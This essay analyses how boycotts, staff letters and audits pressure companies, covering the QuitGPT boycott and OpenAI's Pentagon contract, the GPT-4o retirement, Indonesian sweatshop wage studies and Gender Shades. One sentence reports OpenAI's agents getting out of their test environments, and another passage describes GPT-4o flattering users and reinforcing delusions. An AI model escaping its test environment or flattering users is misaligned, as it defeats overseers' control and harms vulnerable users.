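Companies are still tempted to cheat on a rule that applies to everyone, since one that secretly runs longer shifts can undercut the others. But its rivals now lose money from the cheating, so they have a reason to report it. The larger risk is that the industry writes the rule itself. During RAN's campaign, Citigroup and three other banks developed the Equator Principles, guidelines on the environmental and social risks of the projects they finance. Balsiger notes that the principles did not cover the banks' other business and lacked the accountability mechanisms activists had demanded.

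A group can therefore ask one company to make the cheap changes now, such as unlocking the doors, and the expensive ones once named rivals make them. Meanwhile, it can publicly support a law that would bind them all. Outsiders should be able to check whether the rivals have made the changes. Otherwise, the company can keep saying that its rivals aren't ready.

### An action or an outcome

A demand is easier to check if it describes an action rather than an outcome. "No worker will die in a factory fire" describes the outcome people care about, but fires are rare, so a company that locks its fire doors may still meet that demand for ten years. If the demand is instead "Every fire door will open from the inside during every shift," a visitor can test the doors on any day.

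Demanding an outcome rather than a specific action also makes it easier for a company to excuse failure. Ford blamed its missed fuel-economy goal on surging demand for large sport utility vehicles, which depended partly on its customers. A demand to fit a particular engine by a particular date would have left less room for that explanation. Cage-free egg campaigns take this approach by asking a company to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a stated year.

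The drawback of demanding an action is that the company can do it badly, or do it well and achieve nothing. Campaigners therefore need some reason to think the action will lead to the outcome they want, and such a reason is easier to find for fire doors than for tests of an AI model.

The cost of granting the demand matters too. In the simple version of the model, halving the company's cost per unit of change lets the group demand four times as much change. It is worth spending a few weeks finding the cheapest version of a demand that would still protect the workers.

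Finally, the group needs a way to check whether the company has complied. RAN wanted agreements that a court could enforce, but no company would sign one. RAN checked on Home Depot by training volunteers to recognise old-growth timber and sending them to walk the aisles. Citigroup agreed to publish an annual responsibility report and to give RAN confidential figures every quarter. The quarterly figures helped RAN, but because they were confidential, everyone else had to rely on what RAN said.

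### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose an AI company says, "We will test our models carefully before release." A campaign group could replace this with the following demand:

> From 1 July 2027, Company A and every firm it controls will have an outside evaluator test each model's ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company will hold no stake in the evaluator, and the testing of each model will last at least ten working days. The evaluator will finish before anyone outside the company, including trial customers, can use the model or any later version that has had further training. On the day that access begins, the company will publish the evaluator's own report, including the methods, the results and a description of anything withheld.

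Each element closes a particular way out.

| Element | Wording | Evasion it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Company A and every firm it controls | A subsidiary launches the model and head office says the promise wasn't its own |
| Action | An outside evaluator tests for two named dangers for ten working days | Staff ask the model easy questions for an afternoon and call that careful |
| Trigger | Before anyone outside the company can use the model or a further-trained version | The company calls the launch a "preview" or the new model an "update" |
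| Date | From 1 July 2027, with the report due on the day access begins | The company is always still preparing, or reports months after the launch |
| Public evidence | The evaluator's own report | The company announces that the model passed and nobody can check |

RAN's eight-year campaign against Mitsubishi Electric and Mitsubishi Motors shows why it matters which company a campaign targets. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Turning Conflict into Cooperation*, managers at the two companies considered the boycott illegitimate because RAN treated separate companies as closely connected. One executive soon decided to deal with the problem rather than argue about the name, but a campaign group can't count on that response.

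The new wording still has gaps. The company could test a model, publish alarming results and release it anyway, so the group needs a second demand specifying which results would stop a release. An evaluator that depends on the company's fees may be lenient even if the company owns no shares in it. The trigger also doesn't cover models that only the company's own staff use. A group worried about those models would have to move the trigger to the first day of internal use, which would cost the company more and be harder for outsiders to observe.

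Company A would probably object that ten days is too long to test a small update, and that its rivals will launch while it waits. The group could accept a shorter test for small updates, as long as the evaluator decides which ones qualify, and could send the same demand to every competitor. It should be much less willing to give up the published report, because without it the group would have to take the company's word that it had met the rest of the demand.

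## Applying pressure to AI companies through customers, staff and users

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced pressure from paying customers, its staff and users attached to one of its older models. These groups didn't all want the same thing.

### The QuitGPT boycott before the Pentagon deal

The QuitGPT boycott began over political donations. In January 2026 it became public that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. That was almost a quarter of what the fund raised in the second half of 2025, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The organisers also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal immigration agency, used a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4 to screen job applicants' résumés.

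In early February, QuitGPT set one condition on its website for ending the boycott, which was that OpenAI's executives commit to stop all donations to Trump, to Republicans and to the technology industry's own political fund. Outsiders could largely check whether the executives had complied, because funds like MAGA Inc. have to report their donors. But QuitGPT also listed several other reasons to leave ChatGPT, including delusions among its users, planned advertisements and the effect of data centres on electricity prices. People could join for any of these reasons without caring much about the donations.

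Like many older campaigns, QuitGPT targeted the best-known company rather than the one it thought worst. Its organisers agreed that Elon Musk's AI company was worse, but wrote that hardly anyone used its chatbot, Grok. ChatGPT had far more users, who could easily switch to another chatbot. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information, the organisers quoted the historian Rutger Bregman's view that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. QuitGPT was easy to join, but it later became broader.

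ChatGPT was losing market share before the boycott started. The research firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026 (The Financial News, 2026). A further fall after January would therefore be poor evidence that the boycott worked.

### The Pentagon agreement and the days after it

The boycott grew much larger after a dispute over military use. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In early 2026 the department pressed Anthropic to let it use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person making the decision.

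On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Hours later OpenAI reached its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier sided with Anthropic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026).

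QuitGPT also began campaigning against the Pentagon deal, and ChatGPT users posted guides to moving their accounts to Claude. OpenAI published parts of the contract on 28 February and announced stricter terms on 2 March. On 3 March about three dozen people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* (2026) reported that they demanded a public, legally binding commitment to stay out of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The protest came after OpenAI announced the new terms, so it can't have caused them, although OpenAI may have known it was coming.

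### What the uninstall figures measure

The figure that news reports quoted most came from Sensor Tower, which estimates how people use mobile apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, wrote that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent, or nearly fourfold, from Friday 27 February to Saturday 28 February. The figure doesn't show what share of its users ChatGPT lost, because Lee doesn't say how many uninstalls there were on either day.

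Lee also gave a 9 per cent average "day-over-day" rate for the previous thirty days. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) interpreted this as daily churn, the share of users who leave each day. But an app that lost 9 per cent of its users every day would lose about 94 per cent of them in a month. The 9 per cent is presumably the average of the daily percentage changes in uninstalls. Such an average can be well above zero even when uninstalls are not growing overall. For example, a number that doubles one day and halves the next is back where it started, but its average daily change is plus 25 per cent.

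From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls of ChatGPT were about three times their average for the previous thirty days, but its daily users in the United States were down only 2 per cent on the previous week. Lee also reports larger falls, such as a 13 per cent drop in daily users on the Saturday, but people may use ChatGPT less at weekends anyway. Visits to the website on Sunday were down 17 per cent, but Lee seems to have compared them with the previous Monday.

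Some people who deleted the app may rarely have used it. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, so these figures are a poor guide to OpenAI's income. The evidence that Claude gained is clearer. On 2 March, for the first time, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's mobile audience was still sixty times as large as Claude's.

### What the campaign counted

QuitGPT's own figures rose much faster, but they did not all count the same thing:

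- 17,000 people had signed pledges on the website saying that they had cancelled or would cancel their subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.
- 700,000 users had committed to the boycott, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. The same article cited the organisers' claim that tens of thousands had signed up to quit their subscriptions. In mid-February, QuitGPT defined its running total as people who had shared the campaign on social media or joined on the site.
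- 1.5 million people had taken action by 2 March, which meant cancelling, sharing boycott messages or signing up, as Farrant reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026).
- 2.5 million had cancelled, pledged or shared, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

None of these figures measures cancelled subscriptions. Most could include someone who shared a post but kept paying OpenAI, and someone who both shared a post and signed up might be counted twice. Much of the rise from 17,000 to 700,000 may come from the broader definition. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported that the campaign later claimed four million, based on website signatures, social media shares and what it called credible app usage data.

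The organisers said that four and a half million people had joined through social media and the petition, and estimated that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify either figure. The introduction to its interview overstated the organisers' claim, saying that more than four million people had cancelled their subscriptions.

Even if the estimate is right, the direct loss was small. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions are worth $48 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the $25 billion in annualised revenue that Platformer says OpenAI had reached by the end of February. The organisers also claimed to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, or $7,500 per cancelled subscription. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so no market price could confirm this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*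 considered a drastic case in which ten million users leave, one in twenty of them paying subscribers. In that case, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or 0.4 per cent of its revenue target for the year.

ChatGPT also kept growing, from about 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to the 1.2 billion OpenAI cited in September. It might have grown faster without the boycott, and the totals include free users, but any lasting loss was too small to stop the growth.

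A campaign to reduce OpenAI's revenue might be more effective if it targeted large customers. The organisers say that one supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. That contract would be worth about as much as 4,200 individual subscriptions.

### What changed in the contract

In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company published extracts from the original terms and later added the new ones.

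| Subject | Published on 28 February | Announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | No change announced |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The department "understands" the limit to forbid deliberate tracking with such data |
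| Military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Handling of private information must comply with the laws listed | The department "affirmed" that they will not use OpenAI's services |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No change announced |

The original surveillance clause had two gaps. It forbade only "unconstrained" monitoring, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints. It also covered only private information, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this would have left out location, web-browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. The government can often buy such records without a warrant, and an AI system could combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life.

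The new terms address both gaps but still leave the department some room. If a search aimed at foreigners also collects records about Americans, the department could say the surveillance was unintentional. The promise about the NSA is less certain, because it does not appear in either of the two clauses OpenAI quoted. OpenAI says work for such agencies would need a new agreement, but Altman called it a "follow-on modification", which sounds more like an amendment to the existing contract. The promise may also have added little. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of national security partnerships had already told a colleague that the contract did not cover intelligence agencies' work under the main law governing such work.

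The weapons clause restricts the system only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons anyway, because it provides them only through the cloud and such a weapon would need a model running on board. But a weapon with a network connection could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre. OpenAI also says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they change later, but the published weapons clause gives a date for only one Pentagon directive.

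Fortune reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the new language significantly better on surveillance but said that it did not address autonomous weapons. The amendment therefore met part of what the protesters demanded the next day. It did not address QuitGPT's original demand for an end to the donations, which the organisers were still making when they spoke to Psst.org.

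### Why OpenAI amended the contract

According to Axios's sources, Altman asked the Pentagon to rework the contract. OpenAI says the additions were meant to make its principles as clear as possible. But two days earlier, it had said it was confident that its models could not be used for mass surveillance under the deal. A company that is satisfied with a contract doesn't usually reopen it on the next working day, so some kind of pressure probably led to the change.

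The Decoder credits the boycott's cancellations, along with employees' criticism, with getting OpenAI's attention. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The uninstalls and one-star reviews gave him a reason to act quickly, even if few subscribers left.

OpenAI's staff also put pressure on the company. Before the deal was announced, 96 of them had signed an open letter asking OpenAI to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Gizmodo. Fortune reported that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, publicly described some of the contract's safeguards as "window dressing" after the announcement. Altman also announced the amendment to the contract in a message he had first written for employees. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that OpenAI had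 accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it cared about "placating employees". His claim is weak evidence, because he runs a rival company and later apologised for the memo's tone.

Lawyers and researchers had also found specific faults in the contract. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original wording left legitimate questions unanswered, particularly about new kinds of legal surveillance that AI might make possible.

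The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree to the new terms. It was losing Anthropic as a supplier, and Axios reported that the OpenAI deal was also at risk unless the two sides addressed concerns about surveillance. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. If the department had no plans to track Americans with these models, the new terms would hardly restrict what it intended to do.

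The amendment's terms suggest that legal and staff criticism shaped it more than the boycott did. They cover purchased data, a specific gap in the contract, but do not change the weapons clause, even though QuitGPT was telling its followers that the deal allowed "killer robots". The boycott may still have determined how quickly OpenAI acted. The pressures all came in the same few days, and no similar company made the same deal without facing a boycott, so there is no good way to measure how much each contributed.

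### Whether the new terms hold

Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can tell whether the department is keeping to the new terms. On 3 March, Axios's sources said the two sides had not yet formally signed them. In September, The Intercept (2026) reported on more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

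One of the documents called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. This would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance in February that it was not providing models with their "guardrails off". OpenAI told The Intercept that the document was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the final agreement does not contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Pentagon lawyer first confirmed the document and later withdrew that confirmation, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*.

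OpenAI may be right about the draft. It could help settle the matter by publishing the whole contract, or as much of it as secrecy rules allow. So far it has mostly published the clauses that support its account.

### Staff protests, from Project Maven to *Pacing the Frontier*

Staff who are hard to replace can put pressure on a company by threatening to leave. Google employees did this in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone and satellite footage with AI. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

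Within about two months of the letter becoming public, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. This was a change of practice as well as a commitment. It cost Google little, because the contract was tiny compared with its advertising income, while losing AI researchers would have been expensive.

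The project continued after Google withdrew, and the data company Palantir now supplies a version called the Maven Smart System. Google had also kept the right to do other kinds of military work. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and five months later it signed its new contract with the Pentagon. The signing doesn't show that Google has built weapons. But anyone checking the company only against its current principles would not find a broken promise, because those principles no longer include the pledge.

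A pledge won by staff, like one won by campaigners, may be fragile because keeping it remains a burden after the pressure fades. Google's pledge had no end date, but nothing prevented the company from deleting it.

The open letter of February 2026 shows another limit on what staff can do. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed it, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, asking the two companies to stand together so that the Pentagon could not play one company off against another. But OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks with Anthropic breaking down. If staff pressure had an effect, it was on the terms of the deal.

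In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about how fast the industry is developing its most advanced systems. Such a letter makes it harder for managers to argue that slowing down would only help their rivals, because some of the rivals' staff want the same thing.

Companies endorsed the letter, but endorsing it doesn't commit them to delaying any particular model. The September White House accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. By November, ChatGPT was running on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused some of its training after the letter, but only once its own agents had got out of their test environments, so the pauses are weak evidence that the letter worked.

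### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Public pressure can also push a company to offer a product it has reason to think is less safe. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Users campaigned under the tag #Keep4o to get it back. Within days Altman restored it for paying customers and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The campaign resumed, but OpenAI went ahead.

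In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and said that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. When it later retired the model, however, it gave low use as a reason and said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, though that could be several hundred thousand people.

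The users had a reasonable case. Many had paid for a product that disappeared overnight, along with a style of conversation they had relied on for writing, company or getting through an illness. Some said the newer models were colder and less useful. They were adults, and most had probably come to no harm. If some users were dependent on the model, suddenly taking it away could also harm them, which is an argument for a long notice period and help with the change. Two weeks was arguably not the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised, although his wording was too vague to show that he broke his word.

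The users who most want to keep an agreeable model like GPT-4o may include those it harms most. A model that agrees with everything a user says is pleasant to talk to, so users' attachment to it is poor evidence that it is good for them. But OpenAI could use the same argument to dismiss any complaint from its users. The argument would be more convincing if OpenAI published how often GPT-4o reinforced delusions or dependence compared with its replacement. QuitGPT's website claimed that independent testing had found GPT-4o to be among the worst models for reinforcing delusions. It also cited an OpenAI estimate that about half a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania or psychosis, but that figure covers ChatGPT as a whole and isn't evidence that the chatbot caused their symptoms.

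The two campaigns overlapped, even though QuitGPT gave GPT-4o's effects as a reason to quit. On 12 February, the day before OpenAI retired the model, one user wrote in a post tagged #Keep4o that they had joined the QuitGPT boycott (Townhall, 2026). The boycott's total therefore probably included both people angry that OpenAI had ever offered GPT-4o and people angry that it was taking the model away, and OpenAI could not have satisfied both groups.

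### How quickly companies responded, and for how long

| Pressure | What it threatened | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff over Project Maven, 2018 | Loss of skilled people | About two months: Google gave up the contract and made a pledge on weapons | Google removed the pledge after more than six years |
| GPT-4o users, August 2025 | Subscriptions and goodwill | Days: OpenAI restored the model | OpenAI retired it six months later |
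| Customers, staff and critics over the Pentagon deal, 2026 | Subscriptions, staff loyalty and the deal itself | Three days: OpenAI announced stricter surveillance terms | Outsiders cannot check whether the terms hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Staff loyalty across the industry | Companies endorsed the letter | The September accord set no limit on speed |

The table has only four cases, all of them famous, so it can't show which kind of pressure works best. The quickest responses were also the easiest to make. OpenAI could restore a model it had only just withdrawn, and tightening the contract took only a few sentences. Slowing the development of new models would be a much bigger sacrifice for a company, and no letter or boycott has yet clearly achieved it.

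In the few days when a company is anxious to respond, a campaign could ask for a way to check the company's promise as well as for the promise itself. In March, some OpenAI employees and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the full Pentagon contract and share their analysis with concerned staff, Fortune reported. Such a review would have been a small burden on OpenAI, and the lawyers could later have said whether the final contract contained the phrase "minimal refusal rates".

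## Testing whether a campaign changed conduct

The effect of the QuitGPT boycott is hard to test because there is no similar company to compare OpenAI with. Factories are easier to study because a country may have thousands of them, a campaign reaches only some, and the government may already have been recording wages at all of them.

### What a test needs

Suppose an inspector visits the shoe company's twenty suppliers before the campaign and finds that the fire doors open at four of them. A year later they open at fourteen. The inspector has measured what the factories do, which a new code of conduct would not show. Without the baseline from the first visit, the campaign group would know only that fourteen factories have working doors, and some may have had them all along.

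The group might claim to have raised the share of safe factories from 20 to 70 per cent. But suppose the government also introduced a stricter fire code that year. At the factories of a rival that nobody campaigned against, the share rose from 25 to 55 per cent. Those factories are the comparison group, and the estimated effect of the campaign is

(70 − 20) − (55 − 25) = 20 percentage points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the campaign. That assumption would be wrong if the rival's suppliers had newer buildings with less to fix. The calculation would understate what the campaign achieved if the rival repaired its doors for fear of being the next target.

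The last part of the test is to check for side effects. The shoe company could raise its share of safe factories by dropping the suppliers that lock their doors. Those doors would still be locked, and the workers behind them might lose their jobs. The inspector therefore has to follow the original twenty factories, including any the company no longer buys from.

### Pay in Indonesian factories

The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse used this method to study the campaign against Nike, Reebok and Adidas over their suppliers in Indonesia. The activist Jeff Ballinger had studied workers at Nike plants there and wrote about them in *Harper's* magazine in 1992. CBS broadcast a report the next year, and several other publications followed. Major newspapers printed almost nothing about Indonesian sweatshops in 1990, but their coverage grew and peaked in 1996.

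The data came from an annual government survey of manufacturers, which the law required firms with more than twenty employees to complete. It covered about 13,000 firms in 1990. Harrison and Scorse divided each plant's basic pay by its number of workers, and looked mainly at production workers, whom they treated as unskilled. Their analysis ends in 1996 because a currency crisis disrupted the whole economy the next year.

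The plants reported their own wages, so some may have overstated them. But many admitted to paying less than the legal minimum, and surveys of workers found similar rates of underpayment.

"Targeted" has a loose meaning in this research. Harrison and Scorse's 2004 paper, *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, counted every exporting or foreign-owned textile, footwear or clothing plant as targeted, whether or not it supplied one of the three brands. Their 2005 paper, *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, also used a narrower group, which included only such plants in districts where the campaigns and the press had concentrated. Both groups probably include plants that no activist had heard of, which would tend to make the campaign's effect look smaller than it was.

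The 2005 article gives the simplest before-and-after comparison. The figures are production workers' average yearly pay in 1996 US dollars, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Plants | 1990 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters of textiles, footwear and clothing | $623 | $886 | +$263 (42%) |
| Other exporters | $824 | $905 | +$81 (10%) |
| Foreign-owned plants in textiles, footwear and clothing | $756 | $967 | +$211 (28%) |
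| Other foreign-owned plants | $1,517 | $1,618 | +$101 (7%) |
| Domestic plants in textiles, footwear and clothing | $459 | $613 | +$154 (34%) |
| Other domestic plants | $483 | $661 | +$178 (37%) |

For exporters, the difference-in-differences is $263 − $81, or $182 a year. For foreign-owned plants it is $110, which could be due to chance. The domestic plants in the table neither exported nor had foreign owners, so activists abroad had little influence over them. Pay at these plants rose slightly less in textiles, footwear and clothing than elsewhere. A boom across the whole sector is therefore unlikely, though exporters alone could have had one.

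### Separating the campaign from the minimum wage

The table can't show how much of the $182 the campaign caused, because Indonesia doubled its inflation-adjusted minimum wage in the same period. American groups had filed seven petitions asking the US government to end its low tariffs on Indonesian goods because of how Indonesia treated workers. According to Harrison and Scorse, the petitions complained of restrictions on unions, strikes and civil servants, among other things, but did not mention wages. The Indonesian government chose to raise the minimum wage instead of making the wider reforms.

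A higher minimum wage affects badly paid workers most, and the targeted plants paid badly. By 1996 the minimum was nearly $800 a year. The average exporter of shoes and clothes had paid $623 in 1990, so it would have had to raise wages a lot to comply. The average exporter in other industries already paid $824. The law alone could therefore have narrowed the pay gap between them.

To allow for this, Harrison and Scorse calculated how far each plant's 1990 wage fell short of the 1996 minimum. On average, plants raised pay by about half of the shortfall. The typical shortfall was 50 per cent, so they credit the minimum wage with a rise of about 25 per cent. (The conclusion of the 2005 article says 35 per cent, although its main text says 25.)

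This adjustment can be roughly calculated from the table. The average exporter in the targeted industries needed to raise pay by about 28 per cent to reach the new minimum, so the law would account for a rise of about 14 per cent. Its pay grew 32 points more than at other exporters, which leaves about 18 points for the campaign or something else. The 2004 working paper makes the calculation plant by plant and puts the remainder at about 14 per cent, or nearer 17 per cent after also adjusting for workers' education and changes at the plant.

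The working paper's best-known figure is a 50 per cent rise in real wages at targeted plants, but that combines two effects:

- The minimum wage raised pay by about 25 per cent.
- The campaign raised it by a further 10 to 20 per cent compared with other exporting or foreign-owned plants, or by 20 to 25 per cent in the estimates for exporters that start in 1988.

The 50 per cent comes from adding the law's 25 per cent to the highest estimate for the campaign, so a campaigner who cites it as the campaign's effect is also counting the law's. The paper's figure of 100 per cent is the same rise before adjusting for inflation. The 2005 article, which compares targeted districts with others in the same industries, estimates that the campaign raised wages by 20 to 25 per cent. The final article, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), examines the campaigns' effect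 separately, and its abstract describes the wage increases only as "large".

The campaign's effect on pay is hard to separate completely from the minimum wage's, because the campaign seems to have worked by making plants obey the law. When Harrison and Scorse let the effect of the minimum wage differ between types of plant, they found that exporters in the targeted industries raised pay by roughly the full amount it had fallen short of the minimum. After allowing for this, they found no separate effect of the campaign.

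The penalties explain why the law needed help. In a model that Harrison and Scorse borrow from earlier economists, an employer that underpays its workers makes an extra profit g. It has a chance μ of being caught, and if caught it must pay the minimum wage and a fine F. Underpaying is worthwhile when

(1 − μ)g > μF.

In the mid-1990s the fine for underpaying workers was $50. A plant with 400 workers could save $40,000 by underpaying each of them by $100, so it would gain even with a nine-in-ten chance of being caught. For a plant that supplies Nike, a campaign adds the risk of losing Nike's orders, which may be enough to make it comply.

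A boom among exporters may explain some of the rise in unskilled workers' pay. If the targeted industries had been booming, skilled workers' pay should also have risen faster there than elsewhere. Harrison and Scorse say it did not, and their comparison of 1990 with 1996 supports this. But one of their year-by-year estimates, which covers all plants, shows skilled pay at shoe and clothing exporters growing about 4 percentage points a year faster than elsewhere, the same as for unskilled workers. Among plants that stayed open throughout, this difference in skilled pay growth is smaller and could be due to chance.

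### Jobs, profits and closures

A campaign that raises wages can still hurt workers if their employers then close or cut staff. Averages in the 2005 article suggest that this did not happen overall. The average number of production workers per plant rose from 404 to 766 among exporters in the targeted industries, and fell from 400 to 297 among other exporters. But an average also rises when small plants close, so these figures can't show that the campaign created jobs.

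The working paper follows plants that were open in both 1990 and 1996. After adjusting for their other characteristics, it finds that employment at targeted exporters grew about 8 per cent more than elsewhere, with a standard error of about 8. The true effect could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 8 per cent to a gain of more than 20. The study therefore found no job losses but cannot rule them out, and this estimate leaves out plants that closed.

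The minimum wage did reduce employment, by up to 10 per cent across manufacturing according to the working paper. *No Sweat?* (Mahmood and Powell 2024) reports that the 2010 article found job losses of 12 to 36 per cent, depending on the method.

The evidence on closures is less clear. In the working paper, targeted exporters with more than 100 workers were 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to close in a given year. About 10 per cent of all plants closed each year. The paper found no such effect among smaller plants, but according to the 2010 abstract, smaller plants were the ones that became more likely to close. The working paper also found no link between a plant's closure and how much it had raised wages, so the campaign may have caused some closures in a way other than raising wages, or the closures may have had a different cause.

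Harrison and Scorse also found lower profits and less investment at the targeted plants in their 2010 article. The brands probably lost little. Factory labour made up about 4 per cent of the price of a $90 pair of Nike shoes in 1998, or $3.60, according to an interview Nike published on its website, so doubling those wages would have added less than $4 a pair. Harrison and Scorse acknowledge that a campaign over products with thin margins and no famous brand might lead to more job losses.

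Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, disputes the finding on jobs, arguing that the earlier studies compared plants that were too different. He used the same Indonesian data and a method called synthetic control, which takes a weighted average of untargeted plants, with the weights chosen so that employment before the campaign matches that of the targeted plants. This average is then used to estimate what would have happened to the targeted plants without the campaign. According to Mahmood and Powell, he found that employment in targeted firms fell by 29.8 per cent.

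A loss that large is well outside the range in the working paper, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. It must come mainly from what each study compares and counts. Harrison and Scorse first remove the average effect of the minimum wage, while Makioka's figure includes jobs lost because the campaign made firms comply with the minimum wage. Makioka's matching is an improvement, but the estimate can still be wrong if something else affected the targeted firms after the campaign began. There is therefore fairly good evidence that pay rose, but much weaker evidence that it rose without job losses.

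These studies also measured pay and employment rather than hours or safety, so they would not have detected whether workers in the shoe company's factory got a pay rise but were still kept behind locked doors.

### Face-analysis products before and after an audit

AI companies don't fill in a government survey about how their products behave, so outsiders usually have to make the first measurement. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial products that guess whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that makes Face++. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

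All three products had error rates below 1 per cent on lighter-skinned men but did badly on darker-skinned women. The researchers named the companies. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Product | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
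|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is a change of practice, measured by outsiders in the same way both times. It also shows why independent measurement matters. When the first audit came out, IBM announced a new version and reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women in its own similar test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent. A different rule for which of the product's guesses to count could explain much of the gap, but a customer who relied on IBM's figure would have expected far fewer mistakes.

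Difference-in-differences needs before and after figures for both the named companies and the others, but the test has no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's 31.4 per cent might have been 32 per cent a year earlier, which would mean that the named companies improved much faster. It might also have been 45 per cent, which would mean that products were improving across the industry and that the audit deserves less credit.

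Even without the starting error rates for Amazon and Kairos, we can judge whether they are likely to have improved as much as the three companies in the first audit. IBM's error rate fell the least of those three, by 17.7 percentage points. To match that drop, Amazon's product would have had to start at 49 per cent, about as bad as guessing at random, and Kairos's at 40 per cent. Amazon therefore probably did not improve as much as the companies in the first audit, although Kairos might have.

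Even so, the audit may not be why the products improved. IBM announced its new version the same month the audit appeared, so it had probably started some of the work before it saw the results. Amazon was also under pressure, since civil-liberties groups were already campaigning against police use of its product. The companies also knew that the researchers had used formal portraits of politicians, and a product can improve on those without improving as much on blurred pictures from a street camera. Microsoft said in June 2018 that it had widened the range of faces it trained on, which would help with both kinds of picture.

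Amazon disputed the second audit, arguing that the researchers had used an old version of its product and that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity, which is what the police use such products for. The second point is correct, and it limits what can be concluded from the audit's success. A product that recognises darker-skinned women more accurately may be fairer to them as customers and also better at tracking them, a side effect that error rates don't measure. In 2019 the US government put Megvii on a trade blacklist, accusing it of helping China's surveillance of Muslim minorities.

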